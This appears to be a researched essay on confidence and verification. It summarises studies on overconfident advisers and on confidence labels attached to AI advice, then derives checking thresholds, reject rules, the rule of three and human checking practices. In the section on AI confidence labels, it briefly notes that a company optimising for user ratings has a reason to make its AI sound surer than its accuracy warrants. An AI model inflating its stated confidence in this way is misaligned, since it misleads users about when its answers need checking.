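The witness experiments seem to contradict Kennedy, Anderson and Moore's finding that groups still think well of members exposed as overconfident. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the results differ because the witnesses stated their confidence in words, while the group members mostly showed theirs through posture and tone of voice.

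In their first experiment, 444 people had to choose a partner for a paid task that involved identifying emotions from photographs of faces. Some read a statement from each of two candidates. One candidate was confident of having done better than the vast majority in a practice round, and the other expected to have scored below average. Other participants watched short videos in which the candidates talked about their background. One leaned back with his arms across the neighbouring chairs and spoke firmly, and the other hunched forward and spoke softly. After choosing, participants learned that the two candidates had done equally badly in the practice round, and then chose again.

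The researchers repeated the experiment with female candidates, then with male candidates whom participants either read about or met in person. In the last version, both candidates had average practice scores.

| Experiment | How candidates showed confidence | Chose the confident one at first | Chose the confident one after seeing scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male candidates | Written statement | 68% | 40% |
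| Male candidates | Manner on video | 69% | 67% |
| Female candidates | Written statement | 69% | 38% |
| Female candidates | Manner on video | 71% | 66% |
| Laboratory | Written statement | 60% | 37% |
| Laboratory | Manner in person | 66% | 65% |

Candidates who had said they were confident lost their advantage, but those who had only acted confident kept nearly all of it. One explanation is that people can plausibly deny confidence they never put into words. In another experiment, all the candidates did badly and then denied having been confident. On a scale from 1 to 6, participants rated this denial, and the candidate's trustworthiness, at 3.63 for candidates who had only acted confident and 2.33 for those who had said they were.

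The men in the videos were only talking about where they came from, so arguably they hadn't been overconfident about anything. The next experiment partly supports this objection. Everyone watched the same videos of men answering questions on a tablet, one briskly and one hesitantly. Half the participants believed the men were doing the practice round, and half believed they were rating products. After learning that both men had scored badly, participants were less likely to choose the brisk one if they could connect his manner to the task he had failed. In the first group, 47% chose him, compared with 63% in the second.

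A colleague who argues loudly in a meeting can therefore influence a decision without making a claim that others can check. This is another reason to ask colleagues how sure they are and write down their answers.

### Uncertain advice and unsure advisers

*Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2018) suggests that advisers can express uncertainty in some ways without putting people off, though those who exaggerate to win customers presumably believe otherwise. In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure", but they did not mind advisers who gave a probability or a range of outcomes, or who said that one event was "more likely" than another. When choosing between two advisers, they were more likely to pick the one whose advice was uncertain. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence*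 mentions one exception: people didn't like it when a confident-seeming adviser added "probably".

These studies mostly measured what people thought of advisers, which can differ from how they use the advice. *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2023) therefore reports 12 more studies, in which 17,615 people earned money for accurate predictions, mostly about sports. Participants made their own prediction and then saw one from a statistical model or a human adviser. Some saw only a single figure, such as 45 total points in an American football game. Others also saw a range, such as a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

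People were about 3 percentage points more likely to choose the advice over their own prediction when it included a range. The effect was in this direction in 11 of the 12 studies and statistically significant in seven. It was small, but giving a range clearly didn't bring the penalty that advisers who exaggerate their certainty seem to fear.

Adding a range can make both good and bad advice more persuasive. In one study, Gaertig and Simmons gave some participants good predictions. For others, they made the predictions worse by adding or subtracting a random amount. People followed the good predictions more often, but adding a range increased their use of both kinds by about the same amount. In another study, it made no difference whether the adviser claimed 75% or 95% confidence in the range. People seem to have treated the range partly as a sign of competence, much as they treat a firm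 voice.

### Confidence labels on AI advice

Software can show users how confident an AI system is in each answer. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested when this helps. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five options each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's suggestion labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer.

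The researchers scripted the AI to be right on ten of the 20 puzzles. On eight of the 20, its confidence matched its accuracy, so it was highly confident when right or unsure when wrong. On seven this was reversed, and on the other five it showed medium confidence. Seeing the advice raised participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its accuracy, but by only 2 points when its confidence was reversed.

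Fregosi and colleagues call these conditions "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but they varied resolution. The size of the effect is somewhat uncertain. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so the puzzles with matching confidence may also have differed from the others in difficulty.

Misleading confidence labels led participants both to accept wrong suggestions and to reject right ones. On a measure based on odds, their tendency to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion was about three times as high when the AI was highly confident as when it was unsure (0.46 against 0.14). Their tendency to keep a wrong answer despite a right suggestion was 0.53 when the AI was highly confident and 5.96 when it was unsure, so they ignored much of the good advice an unsure AI gave.

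Participants could barely tell which labels were misleading. On a four-point scale, they rated the advice 0.12 points more useful when its confidence matched its accuracy, but 0.61 points more useful when its confidence was high rather than low. An AI company that relied on user ratings would have a much stronger reason to make its system sound sure than to make the system's confidence informative.

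Fregosi and colleagues contrast their results with a 2022 study by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, which found that making an AI seem more confident than it was could sometimes improve users' decisions. The two findings may be compatible. People often give advice too little weight, and exaggerated confidence can make up for that if the AI still sounds surer of its right answers than of its wrong ones, which is no longer true when the labels are reversed.

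A confidence label can only help if the system has useful confidence to report. When a model's internal signals are more informative than its replies, a label based on those signals could narrow the discrimination gap described in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*.

### AI answers and "I don't know"

Many AI answers come with no confidence label, and just having an answer available can stop people from admitting they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. Some could see an AI's answer.

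The advice was wrong by design. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, and used a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong. The experiments therefore don't measure how accurate AI usually is.

In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. In the second, the figures were 44% and 3%. The other three experiments also measured accuracy and paid some participants for accurate answers.

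| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, access to AI cut the share of right answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. People answered more questions but got fewer right, so besides replacing "I don't know" with mistakes, some must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right. The result was much the same in the fifth experiment, where the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

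In the third experiment, people also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Among unpaid participants, the average rating was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. If we read these ratings as percentages, they were overconfident by about 2 points without AI and about 66 points with it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the tool was bad. But participants had little way of knowing that. Someone used to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash might reasonably have expected good answers, since those models were often right on all but the hardest question when the researchers tried them. Nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right. The experiments also didn't vary how sure the AI sounded. People may have followed its advice because they trusted it, found copying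 an answer easier than thinking, or took its fluency as a sign of knowledge.

Paying for accuracy made people somewhat more careful. They gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so it made sense to answer only when they were more than 50% sure. In the fourth experiment, payment reduced the number of questions on which people consulted the AI from 5.3 out of six to 4.5. They still answered 92% of the questions and got 16% right, which works out to an average loss of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without AI.

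## When to trust a source and when to check it

Checking every claim would catch most confident mistakes, but a check is worth the time and money only when it prevents a larger loss on average. Whether it does depends on how likely the claim is to be wrong, so a source's confidence is useful if it helps the listener estimate that likelihood.

### The checking threshold

Suppose a check costs *c* and finds every error, while an error that nobody finds costs *L*. If a claim has a probability *q* of being wrong, accepting it costs *qL* on average and checking it costs *c*. Checking is therefore cheaper when

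*q* > *c*/*L*.

If a check costs $10 and an undetected error costs $100, checking is worthwhile when a claim has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. The listener should accept a claim that is 95% likely to be right and check one that is 85% likely to be right. Asking a colleague for evidence therefore doesn't imply that the colleague is probably wrong.

People who use weather forecasts face the same choice, and *Predictability and economic value* traces this way of thinking to Ångström in 1922. In *Decisions, decisions…!*, Palmer and Richardson give the example of a precaution that costs a tenth of the damage bad weather would do. The precaution is worth taking whenever the forecast chance of bad weather is above 10%, even though it will usually turn out to have been unnecessary.

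Few checks find every error. If a check finds only a share *s* of them, the expected cost of checking is *c* + (1 − *s*)*qL*, which is less than *qL* when

*q* > *c*/(*sL*).

With the same costs, a check that finds half of all errors is worth making only when the chance of error is above 20%. (The formula assumes that the check never condemns a right answer. If it sometimes does, those false alarms add to its cost.)

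According to *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026), a better check is worth paying for only if its extra cost is no more than the loss that the extra detection prevents. Suppose a quick check costs $4 and finds 60% of errors, while a thorough one costs $10 and finds 90%. If an undetected error costs $100, the quick check is worth making when the chance of error is above 6.7%. The thorough check is worth the extra $6 only when that chance is above 6/(0.3 × 100), or 20%.

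Someone who finds an error still has to fix it. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models an employee who checks an AI system's work and redoes the task after finding a mistake. If redoing it costs *r* and succeeds with probability *p*, detecting an error that would cause a loss of *L* saves *pL* − *r* on average, instead of *L*. If *L* is 100 and a check costs 10 and finds half of all errors, checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 20%, assuming repairs are free and always work. A repair that costs 15 and works three times in four raises that threshold to 33%.

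The person who decides whether to check may also have less to lose than the employer. In Huang and colleagues' main illustration, the difference between success and failure is worth 26 to the institution but only 14 to the worker. Suppose an undetected error does 100 units of harm to an employer and 40 to the employee, and a perfect check takes the employee 10 units of effort. The employee's threshold for checking is a 25% chance of error and the employer's is 10%, so an employee acting sensibly will let through many claims that the employer would want checked.

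### What the four advisers cost

Four advisers each answer 100 questions and get 20 wrong. A claims 80% confidence in every answer, and B claims 95%. C claims 95% confidence in 60 answers, of which three are wrong, and 57.5% in the other 40, of which 17 are wrong. D sorts the answers as C does but claims 99% and 85%. Suppose again that an undetected error costs 100 and a perfect check costs 10.

Each of A's answers has a 20% chance of being wrong, which is above the 10% threshold, so a listener who knows A's record checks all 100 answers and pays 1,000. Factories face the same all-or-nothing choice when they decide whether to inspect parts from a supplier. Michel Baudin's blog (2017) describes a rule that W. Edwards Deming proposed in 1986. The factory divides the cost of inspecting one part by the cost of accepting a defective one. It inspects every part if the share of defective parts is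 higher than the result, and none if it is lower.

With C, the listener can accept the 60 surest answers, since each has only a 5% chance of being wrong. The three errors among them cost 300. Checking the other 40 costs 400, so the total is 700.

A listener who takes B's "95%" at face value makes no checks and loses 2,000 from the 20 errors. A listener who knows B's record treats B like A and loses 1,000. Even a listener who takes D's figures at face value loses only 700, because the error rates they imply, 1% and 15%, are both too low but still fall on the correct sides of the 10% threshold.

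If the check costs 30, the threshold rises to 30% and D's overconfidence does matter. A listener who takes D's confidence at face value accepts the answers that D marks "85%", 17 of which are wrong, and loses 500 more than a listener who knows D's record.

| Adviser | Total cost if a check costs 10 | Total cost if a check costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| B at face value | 2,000 | 2,000 |
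| B, record known | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| C | 700 | 1,500 |
| D at face value | 700 | 2,000 |
| D, record known | 700 | 1,500 |

C's resolution saves money only when *c*/*L* is between 0.05 and 0.425, the error rates of C's two groups of answers. Below 0.05, the listener should check even C's surest answers. Above 0.425, the listener should accept even the doubtful ones. In both cases the listener treats C exactly like A. The saving is largest, at 900, when a check costs 20, because A's listener then loses the same amount by checking everything or nothing.

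Confidence that tracks accuracy helps least when the stakes are very high or very low. An engineer should check every load calculation for a bridge, even if the person who did it is sure it's right, and nobody needs to check answers in a casual pub quiz.

### Chow's rule and error-coverage curves

The same threshold applies to a machine that can reject a case instead of classifying it, such as a letter reader that passes an illegible address to a person. C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for such machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) explains that the machine should reject a case when the expected loss from classifying it is greater than the loss from rejecting it. If an error means a loss of *L*, and rejection means a perfect check and a loss of *c*, Chow's rule is to reject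 when the chance of error is above *c*/*L*.

The rule doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80% confidence, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But errors that move a figure across the threshold do matter, as they did for D when checks became more expensive. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is not the best one when the probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A listener can do something similar by requiring more confidence on subjects where a source tends to be too sure.

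An error-coverage curve shows how well a source's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, without anyone having to decide how bad an error is. To draw one, a researcher ranks the answers by confidence, accepts only the most confident ones, and calculates their error rate. The share of answers accepted is the coverage. The researcher repeats this for every level of coverage, choosing at random among answers with equal confidence.

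| Share of answers accepted | Error rate, A or B | Error rate, C or D | Error rate, perfect sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 80% | 20% | 14.4% | 0% |
| 60% | 20% | 5% | 0% |

Accepting fewer answers doesn't lower the error rate for A and B. C and D have identical curves because D's overconfidence doesn't affect the curve or the AUC.

*Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) explains how Chow's threshold corresponds to a point on a closely related curve, which plots total errors against the share of answers rejected. The slope of that curve is the threshold. Checking C's 40 doubtful answers removes an average of 0.425 errors per check. Each further check removes only 0.05, so a listener with a threshold of 10% should stop after those 40.

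Sometimes people can't compare errors and checks on one scale, for example when an error harms a patient and a check takes an hour of a doctor's time. They can instead set a maximum error rate and accept as many answers as it allows, or fix how many answers they must accept and make the error rate as low as possible. Franc and colleagues prove that the best strategy has the same form in both cases as when a single scale is possible: accept the surest answers down to some cut-off, and choose at random among any that fall exactly on it. With a maximum error rate of 10%, a listener could accept C's 60 surest answers and about nine of the others, but none of A's.

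*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) combines coverage and error rate in one score. If *t* is the chance of being right that an answer needs before it is worth accepting, the score per question is

coverage × (1 − error rate − *t*).

With a perfect check, *t* is 1 − *c*/*L*. When a check costs 10, *t* is 0.9 and C scores 0.6 × (1 − 0.05 − 0.9) = 0.03. Multiplying by *L* gives a saving of 3 per answer compared with checking everything, or 300 over 100 answers.

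How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones can depend a good deal on how researchers measure it. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested the small model Qwen-7B on difficult school science questions. When the researchers ranked its answers by the average probability of their words, 36.9% of the surest 80% were wrong. When they ranked the answers by the model's own judgment of them, the figure fell to 27.1%, and a listener who would tolerate a 10% error rate could accept 46.3% of the answers instead of 0.9%. On a test built around popular misconceptions, self-judgment reduced the error rate among the surest 80% only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and ranking by the total probability of the words did better, at 37.5%.

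A listener can also discard a doubtful claim without checking it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for a similar choice that doctors face. They should withhold treatment when a disease is unlikely enough, treat without testing when it is likely enough, and test in between. Suppose that a listener loses 50 units by discarding a right answer and 10 by checking a claim. Discarding then loses less on average than checking only when the claim is more than 80% likely to be wrong. Even C's doubtful answers aren't that likely to be wrong, so the listener shouldn't discard them.

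Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, used two such thresholds on a language model that filled in small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time. A quick score rated each digit, and a more demanding check settled the doubtful cases. Using the demanding check on every digit solved 44.2% of puzzles, with 5.32 checks per puzzle. Using it only on doubtful digits solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks, and relying on the quick score alone solved 33.6%. On the hardest mathematics problems, where the score was less decisive, cutting the demanding checks from 2.8 to 2 per problem lowered accuracy from 63.5% to 60%.

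### How to test a person or an AI system

To use any of these thresholds, a listener needs to know how often a source's "95%" claims are right. The most direct way to find out is to keep a record of how those claims turn out.

The listener should ask for a numerical confidence level with each claim and write it down before the outcome is known or anyone else has commented. With an AI system, the test should use the format that people will later rely on.

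Many real claims take years to resolve, so a listener can test a source sooner by mixing in questions they already know the answers to. These should be as hard as the real questions, and the source shouldn't be able to tell them apart. Published quiz questions are a poor test of a language model because the answers may have been in its training data.

The listener can then sort the answers into "sure" and "unsure" and compare the error rates. If the rates are about the same, the source's confidence is little help in choosing which answers to check. If the "sure" answers are wrong much less often, the listener can decide whether to accept them unchecked by comparing their error rate with *c*/*L*.

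Small tests can mislead. Suppose a source gets 1 of 12 "sure" answers wrong and 3 of 8 "unsure" ones. The error rates, 8% and 38%, look very different, but if the 4 errors had fallen at random among the 20 answers, a split at least this favourable to the source would occur about 15% of the time. For C's results, with 3 errors in 60 "sure" answers and 17 in 40 "unsure" ones, the chance is less than 1 in 100,000.

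Comparing two sources takes more care, because one may call fewer answers "sure". Someone who is sure of only 10 answers in 100 will probably get a smaller share of them wrong than someone who is sure of 60. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore recommends comparing error rates at the same coverage, for instance on each source's 60 surest answers. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) advises against interpreting error rates based on fewer than 50 accepted answers.

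### What a run without errors shows

A listener may check a source's "sure" answers and find no errors. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives a rule for estimating how high the error rate could still be. If the true error rate is *r*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random checks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *r* is about 3/*n*, so the listener can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 3/*n*. This "rule of three" works well when *n* is above 30. After 60 checks with no errors, for example, the listener can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%.

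Some surgeons were claiming that their keyhole operations had no complications. In the published reports that Eypasch and colleagues examined, no patient had died or lost a limb through an injury to a major blood vessel, but the true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the report.

Suppose checking a claim costs *c* dollars and relying on a wrong one costs *L* dollars. To show that a source's error rate is below *c*/*L*, a listener needs about 3*L*/*c* checks without an error. Together these cost about 3*L* dollars, regardless of the cost of each check. If a check costs $10 and an error costs $100, the listener needs about 30 checks, costing $300, which is worthwhile only for a source the listener will consult many more times.

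The test is also strict enough to reject sources that meet the threshold. C's surest answers do meet it, but because 5% of them are wrong, C would get through 30 checks without an error only about one time in five. After an error, the listener should extend the test and estimate the error rate from all the checks.

Using the upper limit of an error rate in place of the best estimate can make a danger look smaller, even though it seems cautious. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her chance of having the disorder was 1.8% when the rule of three's upper limit was used as the rate of false alarms, but 5.3% when the researchers used their best estimate of that rate.

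The listener also needs a best estimate of the error rate to compare with the checking threshold. If every error rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the best estimate after 60 checks without an error is 1 in 62, or 1.6%. With a threshold of 3%, the listener could stop checking, although the upper limit is still 5%. But Winkler and colleagues warn that this starting assumption is often unrealistic, and that the estimate depends heavily on it when the checks find no errors. A listener who knows how often similar sources go wrong should base the starting assumption on that.

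Even then, under the same assumption, the next 60 answers have about an even chance of containing at least one error. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009) criticise people who treat three as a reasonable upper limit on the number of errors in a future sample.

A clean record means less if the checks were poor. When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If each check finds only half of all errors, 60 checks without a detected error put the upper limit on the error rate at about 10%.

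The rule also assumes that future questions resemble the ones in the test. A source that is wrong on 1% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones has a better than even chance of answering 60 easy questions without an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from cases unlike anything in a system's training data. A system may report low confidence on ambiguous cases but high confidence on unfamiliar ones. A listener should therefore start a new record when the subject changes, the questions get harder or a company replaces the model behind a product.

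It also makes sense to keep checking a few "sure" answers at random. Kiyani and colleagues' method does this because a listener who never checks them can't notice when they start going wrong.

### When a uniform source is still the best one

A source that sounds equally sure of everything may still be the best one available, because it may be right much more often than the others. When a check costs 10 and an undetected error costs 100, C costs an average of 7 per answer. An adviser who always sounds equally sure costs less than that without any checks if they are wrong less than 7% of the time. For example, one who is right 97% of the time would cost 300 over 100 answers, compared with 700 for C. If a check costs 30, an error rate below 15% is enough.

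This advantage disappears when errors are very costly. If an undetected error costs 1,000 and a check costs 10, the threshold for checking is 1%. The listener has to check all 100 of the accurate adviser's answers to find three mistakes, which costs 1,000, the same as with C. If an equally accurate adviser expressed doubt about 30 answers, including the three wrong ones, the listener would need to check only those 30, at a cost of 300.

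A listener can also get some resolution by comparing a source with a second one. Suppose A and another adviser, each right 80% of the time, independently answer 100 questions with two options each. They will agree on about 68 questions and both be wrong on about four of those. Accepting the answers they agree on and checking the other 32 costs about 720, plus whatever the second adviser charges. That is almost as good as C's 700, although neither adviser gives any sign of which answers are weak. The method works less well if both advisers learned the same false facts.

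## Checks that people carry out

People tend to check the answers they doubt. This works well if those are the answers most likely to be wrong, but people have no reason to recheck a mistake they feel sure about.

### Checking only when in doubt

In *A Postdecisional Neural Marker of Confidence Predicts Information-Seeking in Decision-Making*, Desender, Murphy and colleagues (2019) studied how people decide whether to check. Fifteen volunteers saw eight coloured shapes for a fifth of a second and judged whether the average colour was more red or more blue. On three-quarters of the trials, they could then give up one point to see an easier version before giving a final answer. A right answer earned five points and a wrong one lost five, so a second look was worth taking if it raised the chance of being right by more than ten percentage points.

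The researchers recorded the volunteers' brain activity and trained a classifier to distinguish high confidence from low confidence, using trials that offered no second look. On trials that did offer a second look, the classifier helped predict when people would pay for it. They ran this test only on trials where the first answer was right, so mistakes can't explain the result.

*Subjective Confidence Predicts Information Seeking in Decision Making* reports an earlier experiment, with 20 participants, that separated confidence from accuracy more directly. Some displays were hard because the average colour was close to the boundary, and others because the individual colours varied widely. People were equally accurate on both kinds, but they were less confident when the colours varied widely and asked for more information on those displays.

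Overconfident people may check too little and keep their wrong answers. *Information search under uncertainty across transdiagnostic psychopathology and healthy ageing* describes this as a possibility that little research has tested directly.

The physicians in Meyer and colleagues' 2013 study were almost as confident on hard cases as on easy ones. They could ask for more tests, second opinions, referrals or reference materials. More confident physicians requested fewer tests, though the study doesn't prove that confidence was the cause. On harder cases, where they most needed help, physicians asked for more reference materials, but CRICO reports that they mostly didn't seek more tests or consultations.

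Suppose two advisers each get 20 of 100 answers wrong and have time to check 40. Adviser C, who tends to doubt the answers that are wrong, would check the 40 doubtful answers and find 17 errors. Adviser A, who is equally sure of everything, would have to choose 40 at random and would find 8 errors on average.

Someone like A should use either the stakes or a fixed routine to decide which answers to check. If every answer has a 20% chance of being wrong and a perfect check costs $10, A should check any answer where an undetected error would cost more than $50. A routine works better when it is hard to predict how much an error would cost, or when people under pressure would talk themselves out of checking.

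### What different checks catch

Spreadsheets provide some of the best evidence on checking, because researchers can count the errors in them. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) reports that 967 people in 14 laboratory studies made errors in 3.9% of cells on average. If a total depends on 100 cells and errors occur independently at that rate, the chance of at least one error is 98%. Intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets that organisations were using found errors in 94% of them.

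People who build spreadsheets underestimate how often they make errors. In a 1987 experiment by Brown and Gould, nine experienced developers built three spreadsheets each. On average, they rated themselves "quite confident" that their work was accurate, but 63% of the spreadsheets contained errors.

The easiest check is to reread the work. In Panko's data, proofreaders find 81% of simple spelling errors and 66% of more complex ones. But rereading is a poor way to find a false belief, because the person still holds it. Someone who wrongly thinks the tax rate is 20% will see "20%" in the cell and move on. In *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (2007) found no evidence that checking whether a spreadsheet looks reasonable substantially reduces errors or catches the most serious ones.

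Redoing the work by another route can expose mistakes that rereading misses. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. About half of people immediately say that the ball costs ten cents, and they may well repeat the mistake if they go over the same reasoning. But if they use their answer to work out the price of the bat, they get $1.10, which brings the total to $1.20 instead of $1.10.

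One way to check a spreadsheet is to build the whole model again with different software. A 1998 study that did this for two spreadsheets found errors in more than 2% of the cells in each. The method takes a lot of work, and it fails if both versions start from the same misunderstanding.

Another person can also inspect the work line by line. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) describes an experiment in which 60 students looked for eight errors planted in a spreadsheet. They found 63% of the errors on average when working alone. They then met in groups of three and inspected the spreadsheet again, which raised the figure to 83%.

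The groups found no new errors when they met. They only combined the errors that members had already found, and one group lost an error that a member had found alone. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) estimated the effect of combining results without a meeting by merging the individual results of every possible group of three participants. On average, a group would have corrected 81% of the errors. An organisation might therefore get most of the benefit by having three people work separately and merging their lists.

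Even good inspections leave many spreadsheets wrong. If one person removes 63% of the errors from the 100 cells above, the chance that at least one remains falls only from 98% to about 77%. If a group removes 83%, the chance is still about 49%. Software companies therefore inspect and test their code repeatedly. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) reports that they typically spend 30% to 40% of their development effort on these checks, which reduce the error rate from 2–5% of lines to 0.1–0.2%.

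In a 1993 study by Galletta and colleagues, experienced spreadsheet users checked for errors faster than inexperienced ones but did not find more.

Planting errors also helps estimate how many errors a checker has missed. If a reviewer finds seven of ten planted errors and 21 real ones, there were probably about 30 real errors, so about nine remain. But people tend to plant errors that are easy to define, so this method can underestimate how many difficult ones remain. Aurigemma and Panko avoided this problem by using 97 mistakes that students had made naturally. People found about the same share of these as they do of planted errors, but two programs that flag suspicious spreadsheet cells were almost useless.

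### Why independence matters

A second checker is most useful when they notice what the first one misses. If two checkers each catch 70% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%, of errors will get past both. More will get past if there are some errors neither can detect, perhaps because both learned the same false fact. If 15 of every 100 errors are of this kind, each checker catches 70 of the other 85 and misses 15. If those misses are independent, about 2.6 of the 85 will get past both checkers, along with the 15 neither can detect, for a total of about 18% of all errors.

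In general, if each checker catches a share *s* of all errors and a share *b* is invisible to everyone, *k* checkers together miss

*b* + (1 − *b*) × ((1 − *s* − *b*)/(1 − *b*))ᵏ.

| Number of checkers | Errors missed if all misses are independent | Errors missed if 15% are invisible to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17.6% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 15.5% |
| 4 | 0.8% | 15.1% |

When checkers share blind spots, the third and fourth catch almost no additional errors. Someone who assumed the checkers' mistakes were independent would think that four checkers had missed fewer than one error in a hundred, when they had missed about 15.

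Panko's students show a similar shortfall. If each student catches 63% of errors independently, three should catch about 95%, but three caught 83%. The formula gives 83% if no one could see about 16% of the errors. Every error could probably be found, but some were much harder to find than others, which has much the same effect.

A different kind of checker can therefore be more useful than its own success rate suggests. In a 2004 study by Warren Anderson, 65 people and 11 error-finding programs looked for the same 15 planted errors. People found 37% on average and the programs 27%, but they were good at finding different things:

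| Planted error | Found by people | Found by programs |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Date problem (Y2K) | 2% | 36% |
| Sum includes extra cells | 57% | 9% |
| Operations in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |

If a person and a program miss each type of error independently, Anderson's full results imply that together they would find about 54% of the errors, compared with about 55% for two people. Adding a program would therefore help a person about as much as adding a colleague, even though the program finds fewer errors on its own. But this may not be true of real spreadsheets, given how badly such programs did on natural errors.

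### Double-checking medicines

Many hospitals require a second nurse to confirm certain doses before a patient receives them. Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara reviewed the evidence in 2012 and found only one randomised trial in which double-checking significantly reduced errors, from 2.98 to 2.12 per 1,000 doses. At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one error. This may be worthwhile for a drug that can kill but probably not for a mild painkiller. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was not enough to support or reject the practice.

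The second check is rarely independent. In a study published in 2021, Westbrook and colleagues watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses in an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for about 3,500 of those doses, and nurses did one for more than nine in ten. But the second nurse worked independently in only about 1% of cases. Usually the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, such as what the dose should be.

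Among doses that required a double-check, Westbrook and colleagues found no significant link between double-checking and fewer errors. Very few of these doses went unchecked, so the comparison is weak, but it gives no reason to think that a colleague's quick agreement prevents many errors. To make the check independent, the second nurse should calculate the dose from the prescription before hearing the first nurse's answer.

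People may also take less care when they know that someone else is checking. In a 2023 experiment by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 42 people searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone, and the other half saw boards that a robot had already inspected. The robot was reliable at first but later missed five defects. People working with it found 3.3 of those five on average, compared with 4.2 for those working alone, even though both groups looked over almost all of each board.

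This loss of care can cancel the benefit of a second checker. If one careful person catches 70% of errors, and two people who rely on each other catch 45% each, the pair also catches about 70%, for twice the work. The person who did the original work may relax too and make more errors. Checkers would find it harder to rely on each other if they had to report their findings separately and if someone occasionally planted errors to see who caught them.

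### Checklists

Omissions are especially hard to find by rereading because nothing on the page looks wrong. In one of Panko's experiments, 31% of the errors were omissions. A checklist helps because it lists what should be there. It also makes people check at a fixed moment, whether or not they feel doubt.

The best-known example is the World Health Organization's surgical checklist. Among other checks, the team confirms the patient's identity, the operation and its site before the first cut. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues compared about 3,700 patients treated before eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist with about 3,900 treated afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

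Urbach and colleagues (2014) found almost no change in deaths or complications when hospitals across Ontario adopted surgical checklists. They compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals, performed in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, and neither change was statistically significant. The results are consistent with a fall of up to about a fifth in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

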